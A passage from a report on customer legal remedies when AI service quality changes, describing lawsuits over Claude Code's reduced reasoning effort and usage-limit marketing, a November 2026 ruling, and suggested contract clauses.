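| FDA change-control plans | A medical device | A significant change outside the plan | None required for each output |

### The lawsuits over Claude

Customers who get a worse configuration than they paid for may have to rely on contract and consumer law. Subscribers have sued Anthropic in federal court in California over Claude's quality in spring 2026, when the company lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. Panin identifies the consolidated case as *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, No. 3:26-cv-07699-RFL, and writes that it covers the $20, $100 and $200 monthly plans between March 4 and May 6.

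In *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service*, Varona (2026) reported on July 27 that one subscriber accused Anthropic of reducing access to Claude and making "backend decisions that degraded the product's quality". *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), from the newsletter Shopifreaks, describes a complaint in which Isabelo Pascual alleges that Anthropic kept charging full price while Claude Code reasoned less well, lost context and repeated tasks. He also objects to a March 26 change that used up customers' five-hour allowances faster at busy times.

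These are allegations, and Anthropic is defending the case. It published its account of the quality problems in April, before these complaints, so the account is not a reply to the legal claims. Even if the weights stayed the same, as Anthropic said then, customers might still not have received the service they paid for.

A separate case about usage limits shows how a court may treat such promises. Two Max plan subscribers argue that "5x or 20x more usage" suggested a monthly total, which weekly caps kept them from reaching. *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* (Berg, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case as a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception". According to NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing*, the company argued that reasonable customers would understand the figures to apply to each session,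 and pointed to disclosures on its website.

In November 2026, the judge allowed claims for deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract to proceed, and dismissed others. He found that the disclosures were too far removed from the main sales pages to justify dismissing the case at this stage. He ruled that the claims were plausible enough to continue, but did not decide whether Anthropic had misled anyone. The ruling suggests that a provider advertising "16-bit precision" on its sales page shouldn't rely on a technical document elsewhere to excuse switching to 8 bits at busy times.

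The customer in the 32-configuration example has a more specific promise than someone who subscribed to "Claude". If the provider served 8-bit weights or turned on the cybersecurity module, the customer could claim a breach of contract, but would need evidence. Panin advises businesses to demand advance notice of changes to reasoning effort or routing. The customer could also ask for a clause that defines 16-bit precision for the weights, activations and cache, requires the cybersecurity module to stay off in every layer, and gives an auditor access to the logs.
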